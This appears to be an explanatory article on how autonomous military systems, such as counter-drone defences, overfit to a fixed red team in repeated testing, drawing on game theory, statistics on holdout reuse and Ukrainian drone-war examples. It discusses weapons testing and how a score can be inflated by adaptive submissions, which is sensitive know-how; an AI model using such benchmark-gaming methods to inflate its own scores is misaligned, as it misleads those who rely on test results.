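# Overfitting Autonomous Military Systems to a Fixed Red Team in Repeated Testing

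## How red-blue test cycles work and how they can mislead

An autonomous military system chooses its own actions without continuous human control. Armed forces test such a system against a red team, the people or software that play the enemy. When the system loses, its developer changes it and the two sides meet again. This cycle finds faults quickly, but the system can learn to beat the one red team it keeps meeting while remaining vulnerable to tactics that team never uses.

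In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company builds a drone-defence system that finds attacking drones by radar, confirms them with a camera and sends interceptors after them. The red team flies its drones in at about 100 metres, which is sensible because ground-based radar gives poor location data on drones so close to the horizon. A Ukrainian air-defence team told the Kyiv Independent that at low altitude it has "something like five or six seconds" to find, target and destroy a drone. In the test, the system stops 8 drones out of 20. The developer studies the recordings, retrains the detection software on them and makes the radar spend more of each sweep near the horizon. A month later, the red team flies the same approach and the system stops 18 out of 20. The programme office records an improvement, although nobody has yet flown a drone at the system from above two kilometres.

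This process of testing, patching and testing again is a red-blue cycle, and the machine under test is the blue system. The improvement in the example is real against the red team used in the tests, but it may not hold against a different attacker.

### Who does what, and what counts as a patch

The developer builds and repairs the blue system, and the red team attacks it. An independent tester designs the trial, scores it and reports to the officials who decide what happens next. In the United States, that tester is often a government team, and such teams are the main audience for the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). Independent testing prevents the developer from grading its own system, but the developer still learns the red team's habits because the purpose of the cycle is to tell it what the red team did and why that worked.

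Project Flytrap, a series of counter-drone exercises run by the US Army's V Corps in Europe, is a full-scale example of the cycle. In May 2026, soldiers in Lithuania tested more than 50 industry-supplied technologies against a live opposing force (Elliott, 2026, *Defeating the swarm*). US infantry faced British paratroopers during the force-on-force phase (Elliott, 2026, *Counter-drone crucible*). An officer on the project said that "failure is still success" there, because manufacturers get immediate feedback and can change their hardware quickly.

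A patch is any change made in response to a test result, whether retraining, tuning, a new rule or a new operating procedure. The right patch depends on where the fault lies, which is often hard to establish. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) trace the possible faults in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the Pentagon. A system that fails to react to a threat may have a faulty sensor. It may also have misread good sensor data, drawn the wrong conclusion from data it read correctly, or drawn the right conclusion but picked a bad response. Each of these may result from a coding error, an unsuitable algorithm or poor training data.

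Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, treat the tactics for using an autonomous system as part of its design, so a patch can be a new drill for the crew instead of new code. Army Times (2026) reported that at Flytrap a platoon sergeant led soldiers in working out counter-drone tactics during the exercise.

Patches also differ in whether they improve one ability by weakening another. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a Doppler radar, which detects moving objects by the frequency shift in their echoes. If it misses fast targets, the radar has an engineering flaw that can be fixed without giving anything up. Slow targets are harder to handle because wind and stray echoes set off false alarms. Engineers can suppress these by raising the detection threshold, but the radar then misses more real targets.

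The red team's role also depends on the stage of testing. During developmental testing, while engineers are still building the system, the red team helps them find and fix faults. In operational testing, which comes later and under realistic conditions, it helps evaluators judge whether the system works in use. Sparrow and colleagues describe traditional developmental testing as largely a matter of choosing the right physical measurements, while operational testing calls for a judgement of effectiveness and suitability. If the same red team uses the same tactics at both stages, the developer already knows the tactics that the system will face in operational testing.

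That overlap may become more common. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends continuous evaluation across a system's life instead of separate developmental and operational testing, because complete testing before deployment is often impossible and many of the most serious failures are very rare. This reasoning is sound, but continuous evaluation also gives a single red team more chances to both help improve a system and judge it.

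### Opponent overfitting and the opponent gap

Opponent overfitting occurs when a blue system improves against the opponents used in development but not against other opponents. To detect it, a tester needs a held-out opponent, which is kept from the developers and used only for evaluation. The opponent gap is the blue system's win rate against opponents used in development minus its win rate against opponents it has not met.

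Suppose the tester in the drone example has a second team in reserve, which flies in high and dives on the target. Suppose also that the developer could have chosen either of two patches. One adds a second radar that looks only at the horizon. The other keeps the single radar and takes sweep time away from the upper sky. If each figure is an exact win rate, with no luck in it, the results might look like this:

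| State of the system | Win rate against the red team (low approach) | Win rate against the held-out opponent (high approach) | Opponent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any patch | 40% | 50% | −10 points |
| With a second radar | 90% | 55% | 35 points |
| With sweep time moved to the horizon | 90% | 30% | 60 points |

The starting row shows the gap before any patching. This matters because a held-out opponent that is simply better at its job can produce a large gap even if nobody has patched anything. Here the high approach was slightly easier to stop at the outset. The sign of overfitting is the growth in the gap, which is 45 points with the second radar and 70 with the redirected sweep.

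Overfitting to a fixed red team resembles ordinary overfitting in machine learning, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples and does worse on new ones. Haugh and colleagues mention image-analysis systems that learned to tell US from Russian military equipment by whether the picture was brightly lit. Such errors are more likely when examples are scarce. Developers who have only a few examples of a rare event commonly reuse them many times, and Sparrow and colleagues warn that this raises the risk of fitting the quirks of those few. Checking the model on different subsets of the same data helps little, because the subsets are all alike. A red team that flies one approach 20 times has much the same effect, because the 20 results are closer to one example than to 20 different ones.

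The standard defence against ordinary overfitting is to test on separate data, and the Department of Defense guidebook tells testers to do so. A photograph classifier's errors do not affect which pictures it meets later, so this method works well as long as the test pictures resemble those the classifier will meet in use.

An enemy chooses its tactics after studying the system. The defence with the redirected sweep would win 60% of the time against attackers who split their flights evenly between low and high. But an enemy who has worked out the weakness flies high every time, so the defence would win only 30% of the time. Sparrow and colleagues doubt that statistical sampling can settle how well an autonomous system performs, because the relevant mix of situations is likely to be unknown "even in the absence of an adversary". With an adversary, the mix also changes in response to the system.

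The air war over Ukraine shows how closely an attacker can fit its tactics to a particular defence. In May 2025 Russia began flying attack drones in at more than two kilometres, Ukraine's air force spokesman said in remarks carried by the Kyiv Independent. Radar detects drones more easily at that height, so the change would have been a mistake against a defence limited by its radar. It made sense against Ukraine's defence because it put the drones out of reach of machine guns and mobile fire teams. By March 2026 the Ukrainian commander-in-chief was describing a shift to extremely low flight, according to Kyiv Post's *Shaheds Now Hug the Ground, Ukraine Expands Anti-Drone Shield*. Russia now uses both tactics. The same air force spokesman told RBC-Ukraine that the drones can come in either above the mobile teams' reach or low behind the terrain. *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025), a paper from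 Carleton University, describes a change of equipment as well. Russia was the first to guide small attack drones by fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect. Tests against radio-controlled drones would not have measured how well a defence could stop these.

### A specialised system and a biased score

People often confuse two faults that repeated testing against the same red team can produce. The first is in the blue system, which has become specialised, meaning that its abilities now suit this red team at the expense of others. The second is in the measurement, because the system's score against this red team is no longer a fair estimate of how it would do against anyone else.

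The table shows how the two patches differ. The second radar made the system better against both opponents, so the developer did nothing wrong. Yet 90% is far too high as a forecast of how the system would do against an attacker who comes in high. The redirected sweep also scored 90%, but it left the system worse against that attacker than before the patch. Testers therefore cannot distinguish the two patches by the red team's score. Sparrow and colleagues similarly conclude, from an engineering perspective, that testers cannot verify a system's decision-making from mission-level results alone and need to see its inner workings to learn why it acted as it did.

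A score can become misleading even when the system's real ability hasn't changed. A developer who tries five equally good patches and keeps the one that scored highest on retest will usually report a figure that is too high, because part of the winner's lead was luck. A system can also specialise without its score becoming misleading. If a cliff rules out any high approach to a site, the site needs a defence specialised in low drones, and 90% is an accurate score for it.

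The distinction matters in practice because the two problems need different fixes. Testing against a held-out opponent corrects the estimate of the system's performance but doesn't improve the system. Training against a wider range of opponents may improve it, but its score against the familiar red team will still overstate how well it performs against new ones.

### Why the red team stays the same

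Programmes test against the same opponent repeatedly partly to save money. Skilled red teams are scarce, and the Department of Defense guidebook lists the cost of people and infrastructure among the drawbacks of adversarial testing, along with wear on the system from repeated attacks. It also states that the testers' assumptions about the enemy may not match real threats. A new opponent requires new equipment, new training and a new safety case for the range, and the test result may then delay the programme.

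The better reason to keep the red team fixed is that scores stay comparable between tests. If the developer changes the blue system and the tester changes the red team in the same month, nobody can tell which change affected the score. Engineers rerun old tests after every modification to check that nothing has broken, a practice called regression testing, and this requires the opponent to stay the same. That alone is a reasonable argument for keeping one fixed red team.

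Buyers also want comparable results, which is one reason to keep the same red team. Falcon Peak, a recurring US counter-drone exercise, began partly to help the armed services make faster purchasing decisions. In September 2026 its organisers made every company connect to one command-and-control platform, which served as the baseline for measuring them all, as Vincent (2026) describes in *What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise*. The shared platform fixes the software but still lets the enemy vary. The test setting can also become routine. An officer in charge pointed out that the desert range had little interference from buildings or radars, and the next exercise will move to a city, Vincent (2026) reports in *Northcom's next counter-drone demo will be its first in an urban area*.

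Small samples can also make test results misleading. At least 20 vendors took part in the September exercise, with between 15 and 30 opportunities to intercept. Spreading 20 attempts evenly over four enemy tactics leaves five for each, too few to show anything except a very large difference. Public demonstrations often involve even fewer attempts. At a NATO range in Latvia in May 2026, one company's interceptor hit its target, missed on the second attempt and hit again on the third (Ruitenberg, 2026, *At a NATO range in Latvia, hits and misses*). If an engineer had adjusted something after the miss, the third flight would have looked like proof that the adjustment worked.

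### The evidence and its distance from real weapons

The firmest results are mathematical. Proofs in game theory and statistics show that beating one opponent does not necessarily help against another, and that a test becomes less useful as developers reuse it. These proofs are for simplified contests that, unlike any battlefield, have fixed rules and known scores.

Most of the measurements come from games and simulations, where a researcher can freeze a patched system, train a new attacker against it and play thousands of rounds at almost no cost. This makes the opponent gap easy to observe. These experiments establish that opponent overfitting occurs in the kinds of learning systems that militaries want to use. Researchers cannot use them to determine how large the effect is in a given weapon, because weather, terrain and the price of a lost drone limit what an attacker can try in the field.

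Official test rules are closer to weapon programmes, but they describe what testers should do rather than what any programme did. Military trials use real hardware and soldiers, though very little data from them is published. Elliott reports that manufacturers at Flytrap could change their systems quickly after a failure, but gives no scores from before and after a change, so an outsider cannot calculate a gap.

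War provides the adaptive enemy that most tests lack, but without experimental controls. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) follows the drone war over Ukraine through 2026. Ukraine expanded its fleet of interceptor drones in the spring, and by May they had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones. Russia then turned to jet-powered models, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the share of drones that Ukraine shot down fell. In October Ukraine was shooting down about 55% of the jets with a mixture of aircraft, gun turrets and interceptors, according to *Russia is building jet drones that fly 800 kilometers per hour* (Mukhina, 2026). The decline may partly reflect opponent overfitting on a national scale, but the jets also fly several times faster than the propeller drones they supplement and would strain any defence, including one that had never specialised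 in slower targets.

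## Game theory: why beating one opponent says little about the next

Game theory is the mathematics of contests in which each side's result depends on what the other side does. A model with only three attack routes shows how a defence can score higher after every patch and still become easier to beat.

### Strategies, best responses and exploitability

A strategy is a complete plan of what a player will do in every situation that may arise. Suppose a defence has to watch three approach routes and can divide its coverage, meaning its radar time and interceptors, among them in any proportion. Its strategy is the three shares c₁, c₂ and c₃, which add up to 1. The attacker's strategy is the set of probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃ with which it picks each route. On any one route, the defence wins with probability 0.3 + 0.6 × (share of coverage). It therefore wins 30% of the time on a route that it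 ignores and 90% on a route that gets everything. Equal shares give 50% on every route. Averaged over the attacker's choices, the win rate is

u(c, q) = 0.3 + 0.6 × (c₁q₁ + c₂q₂ + c₃q₃)

The best response to an attacker is the strategy that scores highest against that attacker:

BR(q) = the c that maximises u(c, q)

For a red team that uses only the first route, q = (1, 0, 0). The best response puts all the coverage on that route, which gives 90% there and 30% on the other two.

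Exploitability is how much a strategy loses, relative to optimal play, against the opponent that is worst for it. Optimal play here means the value of the game, v, which is the highest win rate that the defence can guarantee whatever the attacker does. In the example v is 50%. Equal shares achieve it, and no other division does better, because at least one route always gets a third of the coverage or less and the attacker can choose that route. So

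exploitability(c) = v − (the lowest u(c, q) over all q)

Equal shares have an exploitability of zero. Putting everything on the first route has an exploitability of 50 − 30 = 20 points.

A developer who keeps the patches that raise the score and discards the rest moves the defence towards the best response to its red team, whether or not anyone intends this. Against a red team that uses only the first route, nothing affects the score except c₁, so every patch that survives the retest raises c₁. The extra coverage has to come from the other routes:

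| Share of coverage on route 1 | Win rate on route 1 | Win rate on routes 2 and 3 | Opponent gap | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 60% | 66% | 42% | 24 points | 8 points |
| 80% | 78% | 36% | 42 points | 14 points |
| 100% | 90% | 30% | 60 points | 20 points |

Real developers rarely find the exact best response. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) assumes only a procedure that takes the current version and, if it can, returns one that does somewhat better against a given opponent. That is a fair description of a patch, and repeated patching against the same opponent pushes the system toward the best response to that opponent.

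The lowest score over all opponents is easy to find with three routes but very hard to find in most real contests. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, measured how much a tester misses by trying only familiar opponents. They took 43 programs that play rock-paper-scissors a thousand times in a row, most of them from old competitions. Each program lost by an average of 316 points to whichever of the other programs did best against it. When the researchers trained new opponents against each program separately, the best of these won by an average of 420. Testing with only the known programs therefore found about 75% of the weakness that training uncovered. The 420 is itself a lower limit, since a better-trained opponent might win by more. Experiments on patched agents use fresh adversaries because familiar ones can miss weaknesses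 in this way.

### Trade-off and neglect

The table shows a trade-off, in which the patch improves the score against the red team by weakening the defence against another attacker. Other patches improve that score without weakening the defence anywhere. Suppose the developer leaves the coverage equal and installs a fixed camera on the first route, which adds 40 points there. The defence now wins 90% of the time on the first route and still wins 50% of the time on the others. Its score against the red team has risen as much as in the table, but its worst case has not changed. The problem here is neglect, because the developer spent money and time on the first route, which does not help against an attacker who prefers the second.

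Neglect also raises exploitability, even though no result has got worse. With the camera in place, the developer could move all the ordinary coverage off the first route and split it between the other two, giving win rates of 70%, 60% and 60%. Optimal play now guarantees 60%, so a defence that still wins only 50% on two routes has an exploitability of 10 points.

The two cases need different fixes. A developer can fix neglect by continuing to develop the system, since cameras on all three routes would bring the defence to 90% everywhere. In a trade-off, moving coverage between routes cannot bring all three above 50%, so the developer needs either a better balance or more equipment.

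Neglect can occur even when one strategy beats every opponent. Raghu, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?*, studied a game in which an attacker tries to move pieces up a ladder of K levels. Each turn, the attacker splits the pieces into two groups, the defender destroys one group, and the pieces in the other move up a level. The attacker wins if a piece reaches the top. To play perfectly, the defender assigns each piece on level l a weight of 2^−(K−l), which doubles with each step up and equals 1 at the top, and always destroys the heavier group. If the pieces weigh less than 1 in total at the start, the surviving group weighs less than a half. Its weight doubles when it moves up but stays below 1, so no piece can ever reach the top.

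This defence wins against every attacker, so a defender doesn't have to do worse against one attacker to beat another. Raghu and colleagues nonetheless found that defenders trained on an optimal attacker, which splits the pieces as evenly as possible, did much worse against a weaker attacker that makes lopsided splits. Lopsided splits should be easier to defend against because the heavier group is more obvious, but the defenders had had little practice with them. Some even chose to destroy an empty group and let the other group advance. In the same study, defenders trained against an attacker that was itself learning did better against the unfamiliar attacker.

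### Going round in circles

Whether replacing a stale red team works depends on whether the system keeps what it learned from the old one and whether the contest is transitive. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a transitive game as one in which, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. In a non-transitive game, C may beat A, as in rock-paper-scissors.

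The three-route contest is non-transitive. Suppose three companies each field a defence and an attack force. Company A covers only route 1 and attacks by route 3, company B covers route 2 and attacks by route 1, and company C covers route 3 and attacks by route 2. When A meets B, A's defence wins 90% of the time because B attacks the one route that A covers, while B's defence wins only 30%, so A beats B. By the same arithmetic, B beats C and C beats A, so none of the three is the best.

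Now suppose that a programme changes its red team after every cycle and each time patches the defence fully against the current one, with no further thought for the last:

| Cycle | Red team's route | Score before the patch | Score after the patch | Worst route after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 50% | 90% | 30% |
| 2 | Second | 30% | 90% | 30% |
| 3 | Third | 30% | 90% | 30% |
| 4 | First | 30% | 90% | 30% |

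After the fourth cycle, the defence is identical to the one after the first. The programme has recorded four large improvements, three of them of 60 points, but the system's worst case is now worse than the original's. Changing the red team prevents this only if the patches don't weaken the defence elsewhere, because cameras stay where the developer put them.

Bringing the old red teams back for every test helps only if somebody looks at the separate scores. The fully specialised defence wins 90%, 30% and 30% of the time against the three red teams, which averages 50%. Equal shares also average 50%, and so does every other division of the coverage, because the shares always add up to 1. Reporting only the average would therefore hide the difference between the safest defence and the most lopsided one.

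Balduzzi and colleagues prove a general version of this for games in which both sides choose from the same set of agents. Any such game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, the result of a match is the difference between the two agents' ratings. In the cyclic part, each agent's wins and losses cancel out over the full range of opponents. They conclude that when the cyclic part is large, self-play, in which a system trains against its own latest version, can fail to make overall progress because the system improves against one opponent while getting worse against another.

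They also point out that a small set of opponents can hide a cycle, so it "is not enough to beat the agents you know". Someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is simply better. Similarly, a programme's results against the red teams it has already met cannot rule out an opponent that reverses the ranking.

### Fictitious play

Cycling comes from forgetting earlier play, so one remedy is to respond to the whole history of the contest. The mathematician George Brown proposed such a procedure, called fictitious play, in 1949 to calculate the solution of a game. Each side tallies everything the other has done and, in each round, plays the best response to that tally. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, notes that Brown had the two sides move in turn, although modern authors usually have them move at the same time.

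In the turn-by-turn version on the three routes, each side puts all its effort on one route per round and settles ties in favour of the lower-numbered route. The red team opens on route 1, which the defence covers, and then moves to route 2. The tally is now one attack on each of those routes, so the tie rule keeps the defence on route 1. The red team attacks route 2 again, and this time the defence follows, but in the fourth round the red team switches to route 3. After 12 rounds, the defence has spent five rounds on route 1, three on route 2 and four on route 3. Coverage divided in those proportions would win 55%, 45% and 50% of the time on routes 1, 2 and 3. The worst case is therefore 45%, up from 30% after one round and 40% after six.

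Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that this always works in the long run for two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, if the players have finitely many options. The worst-case result of the accumulated strategy converges to the value of the game. However, her theorem covers the average over all rounds, not the latest move. In the example, the defence in any round still covers a single route and wins 30% on the other two. A military programme normally fields its latest version, which the guarantee does not cover. To benefit from the guarantee, the programme would have to divide its coverage in the accumulated proportions or switch unpredictably among all the versions it has built.

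Convergence can also be extremely slow. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that after t rounds the remaining shortfall shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t. At that rate, cutting the shortfall to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds. The conjecture holds for games like the three-route one, in which the defence gains only by matching the attacker's choice, provided both sides settle ties by a fixed rule. It is false in general. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, built a game with ten options a side in which the shortfall shrinks only as the cube root of the number of rounds. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then gave a computer-checked proof that there is no limit to how slow convergence can get. In one of their games, with 20 options a side, cutting the shortfall to a tenth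 takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. The researchers designed these games to be difficult, and an ordinary contest may converge much faster. But a programme that can run only ten live tests should not rely on a theorem about long-run convergence.

### The double-oracle method

The double-oracle method also keeps old opponents, but it works out how much weight each one deserves instead of counting how often it appeared. McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced it in 2003, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, for a robot that must cross a mapped building while an adversary places sensors to watch it. An oracle here is any search that finds a best response. The method has four steps:

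1. Start with a short list of strategies for each side, perhaps one each.
2. Solve the small game in which both sides may use only the strategies on their lists. The solution is a mixture for each side.
3. For each side, search the full game for the best response to the other side's mixture.
4. Add the new best responses to the lists and return to step 2. Stop when neither search finds anything new.

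On the three routes, suppose the defence's list begins with "cover route 1" and the attacker's with "attack route 1". The attacker's search finds route 2, and in the next round the defence's search adds coverage of route 2. The solution of the small game is now an even split between routes 1 and 2, and the defence wins 60% of the time against every attack on the list. The attacker's next search finds route 3, where the defence wins only 30% of the time. The defence then adds coverage of route 3, the solution becomes an even split across all three routes, and the fifth pair of searches finds nothing new.

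The method must end because the game has finitely many strategies and each round adds at least one. When it ends, neither side can improve by changing, so the defence has its best possible guarantee. Before then, the two searches give bounds on the value of the game. When the defence was winning 60% on two routes, the attacker's search had found a way to hold it to 30% and the defence's search could find nothing better than 60%, so the value had to lie between 30% and 60%.

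In practice, the method often needs only a small part of the full game. On one map with 328 possible sensor placements, McMahan and colleagues reached a solution in 47 rounds and about 8 seconds, while solving the whole game at once took 104 seconds. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) report in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that a few tens or hundreds of rounds usually produce strong play even in enormous games. For still larger games, researchers replace the exact search with machine learning. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) survey this approach in *Policy Space Response Oracles*.

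A programme that runs out of money halfway has no such guarantee. In the three-route example, the defence's true worst case stays at 30% until the final round. In other games it can get worse along the way. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) gives a small game in which exploitability, added over both players, doubles from 2 to 4 before the method finishes. The same paper offers a variant in which exploitability never rises. When the variant works out each side's mixture, it restricts that side to its list but lets the opponent use any strategy in the full game.

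### What the guarantees require

Both procedures need a complete model of the game, with every strategy available to each side and the result of every pairing. McMahan and colleagues could supply one because they knew the building, the sensors' capabilities and all the places where a sensor could go. A military tester doesn't have a complete list of the enemy's strategies. Before Russia flew drones guided by fibre-optic cable, a model of drone attacks might have included many kinds of radio link but no cable, and its solution would have been optimal only within that model.

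They also need a search that finds best responses. *Online Double Oracle* (2021) shows that if every search comes within a small margin of the best response, the final strategies are within the same margin of optimal. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) assumes an exact search in its proof that the method finishes. A human red team with a week on a range gives no assurance that its attacks are best responses, or even close to them. If the team never thinks of the third route, the double-oracle method stops after three rounds with a reported win rate of 60% against every known attack, but an enemy who does think of that route holds the defence to 30%. The defence has then overfitted to a whole list of opponents, even though the testers followed the procedure faithfully.

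The zero-sum condition is easier to overlook. An attacker may care about the cost of its missiles while the defender cares only about the city, so an outcome can be bad for both. Fictitious play can then fail, and Berger recalls an example by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, with three options per side, in which the tallied frequencies of each side's choices never converge.

### When the argument fails

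If one strategy is strong against every opponent, specialising is harmless. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that in a purely transitive contest the choice of training opponent makes no difference to the solution, because whatever raises the system's rating helps against everyone. A faster interceptor is close to this case. A fixed red team would then work well for training until the system wins nearly every time. After that, further improvements barely change the score, so the developer can no longer learn from the tests.

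Even an unbeatable strategy can take many rounds to find by answering one opponent at a time. Zhang and Sandholm describe a game in which two players each name a number, the higher number wins, and winning by exactly one scores double. A player who names the highest allowed number never loses. But the best response to 7 is 8, and the best response to 8 is 9, so the double-oracle method moves up only one number per round. If the players build their numbers from 20 yes-or-no decisions, reaching the highest number takes on the order of a million rounds.

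The argument also weakens when skills transfer between tactics. In the drone example with the second radar, the patch added 50 points against the low approach and 5 against the high one, so a tenth of the gain carried over. If all of it had carried over, the opponent gap would not have grown. Better software for telling drones from birds might transfer almost completely between routes, but a rule about where to point the radar would not. Game theory cannot determine how much transfers in a particular system, so testers have to measure it with an opponent the developers have not seen.

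*On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) places real-world games on a spectrum from fully transitive to fully cyclic. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that in most games people enjoy, players of moderate skill can beat one another in long cycles, but the cycles shrink as skill rises. They prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, though these are weak strategies that nobody would play to win. Samples of computer players from several games fitted the proposed pattern, and *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found it in chess by counting rock-paper-scissors cycles. If weapons resemble chess, cycling is less of a problem for a mature system tested by an expert red team than for a prototype.

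Dividing limited coverage among several routes resembles Colonel Blotto more than chess. In Blotto, two players spread a fixed budget over several areas, and whoever bids more on an area wins it. Czarnecki and colleagues found that the better the players were, the more strategies they had to mix to avoid being beaten. An air defence contains both kinds of problem, since accurate tracking helps against every attacker, while radar time spent on one sector is lost to another. The danger of cycling is therefore greatest for patches that reallocate something scarce, which are often the easiest to make between two tests.

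## Statistics: how repeated use wears out a red team's score

A red team's score can rise even when none of the patches has improved the blue system. Suppose a developer tries 20 patches, all of them useless, on a system whose true win rate against the red team is 70%. The tester scores each patched version on 100 engagements. A score's standard error, its typical distance from the true win rate p, depends on the number of engagements n:

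standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.7 × 0.3/100) ≈ 0.046

That is 4.6 percentage points, so scores of 65% and 75% are both unremarkable. But the developer reports the best of the 20, and the largest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the middle:

expected best score = 70 + 1.87 × 4.6 ≈ 79%

The programme has recorded a nine-point improvement that is entirely due to luck. With five useless patches, the best would average 75%, and with a hundred, about 81%. Small tests make the problem much worse. If each version gets only 20 engagements, roughly as many as the whole Falcon Peak exercise included, the best of 20 versions averages about 88%.

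The tester can remove this error by running the winning version through another 100 engagements, where it will average 70% again. The rerun stays fair only if nobody uses its result to choose between versions.

### Choosing each patch after seeing the last score

The 20 patches could all have been written before testing began, but in a real red-blue cycle the developer chooses each patch after seeing how the earlier ones scored. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis. The final score is no longer an independent test, because earlier results helped shape the system being scored. The error can also grow much larger, since a developer can combine many lucky results instead of picking one. This risk is greater when the engagements are reused, as when a simulator replays the same 100 scenarios for every version.

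*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that combines lucky guesses into a high score. A contestant guesses n hidden yes-or-no labels and sees the score of every attempt. The contestant submits k sets of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each label. The vote adds together the slight advantage that each kept set has on these particular labels. The final score exceeds 50% by an amount proportional to √(k/n), although the contestant has learned nothing that would help with new labels. If the submissions are fixed in advance, the error, meaning the gap between score and true accuracy, grows only as √((log k)/n). Going from 20 submissions to 2,000 multiplies the error by ten under the attack and by about 1.6 without it.

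A developer can make the same mistake innocently. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, another 10,000 held back for checking, and 10,000 measurements on each example. The labels were random, so no method could be expected to beat 50% on new data. As a seemingly sensible precaution, the analyst kept only the measurements that appeared to predict the label in both sets, then combined the best 500 into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-back examples but 50% on fresh ones.

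### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a program called Thresholdout, which controls what the developer learns from the reserved data. Applied to a red-team test, the developer would have full records of one set of engagements, the training set, while the tester keeps a second set, the holdout, sealed. For each version that the developer submits, the program takes these steps:

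1. It calculates the win rate on both sets.
2. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold, such as four points, it returns the training-set rate. The developer learns only that the two sets agree.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout rate with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget of corrections, B.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold. The two kinds of noise together hide the influence of any single sealed engagement, so the developer cannot tune the system to it. With high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance τ of the true win rate until the budget runs out, however the developer chooses the versions. The number of sealed engagements required grows roughly as √B × log k/τ², where k is the number of versions submitted. A developer can therefore ask a great many questions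 if its own data are reliable, but will soon use up the budget if it keeps overfitting.

The constants in the proof are too large for a live test programme. For 20 versions, a tolerance of 10 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one correction, the theorem requires more than a million sealed engagements. Running about 335 new engagements for each version would give the same assurance with 6,700 in total. Dwork and colleagues say the values in their proof are not meant for direct use, and Thresholdout still prevented overfitting in their simulation with much looser settings. The method is better suited to a simulator that has to answer thousands of queries than to a range that hosts a few tests a year.

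It also assumes that the sealed engagements are independent samples from the conditions in which the developer wants to know the win rate. If the sealed set has a different red team from the training set's, the training-set rate may be wrong for nearly every version, and the budget will run out almost immediately.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, estimates only how good the best version so far is. If a new score beats the best published score by at least a set margin, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of 10 points, the published score can change only about ten times, however many versions the developer submits. That leaves so few possible sequences of published scores that an ordinary statistical bound can cover them all at once.

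The price is that the developer gets no score for a version that fails to beat the best. The table compares what each approach reveals with how far its published scores can be from the truth, leaving out constants:

| Approach | What the developer learns | Worst-case error after k versions and n engagements |
|---|---|---|
| Versions fixed in advance | Every score, at the end | √(log k/n) |
| Ordinary scoreboard | Every score, immediately | At least √(k/n) under attack |
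| Ladder | A new score only after a clear improvement | (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) |
| Reusable holdout | Agreement with the developer's own data, or a noisy correction | About √(√B × log k/n), until B corrections are spent |

The Ladder limits the harm from adaptive choices but cannot remove the luck in the best-of-twenty example. Blum and Hardt prove that no method can bring the worst-case error below the order of √(log k/n), even when the versions are fixed in advance.

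A recent variant makes it possible to put numbers on a small test. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, reduce the feedback to a single bit, telling the developer only whether the new version beat the best so far. The score of the version that makes the j-th improvement is then within

ε = √(ln(2N/δ)/(2n))

of the truth, where N is the number of possible histories up to that improvement and δ is the accepted chance of error at that step. With 20 submissions, at most three improvements, 100 engagements and 95% confidence overall, the margin is about 15 points for the first version and 22 for the third improvement. With 1,000 engagements, the margins shrink to 5 and 7 points.

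*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the original Ladder, too, is vulnerable to severe overfitting when the test set is small. Yet organisers do reuse small sets heavily. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the ARC Prize, a competition in abstract reasoning for AI systems, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, and its organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

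### Detailed feedback

Red teams rarely report a single number. A useful test report breaks the results down by altitude, weather, number of attackers and so on, and a version can be the best on one of these measures without being the best overall. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that reporting several measures weakens the Ladder's protection. When users may weight the measures as they like, the test data needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of measures. If the number of measures is fixed, the data needed grows as log k. Once the number of measures reaches a modest multiple of log k, the data needed grows as √k, the same rate as when the tester has to give an accurate score for every version.

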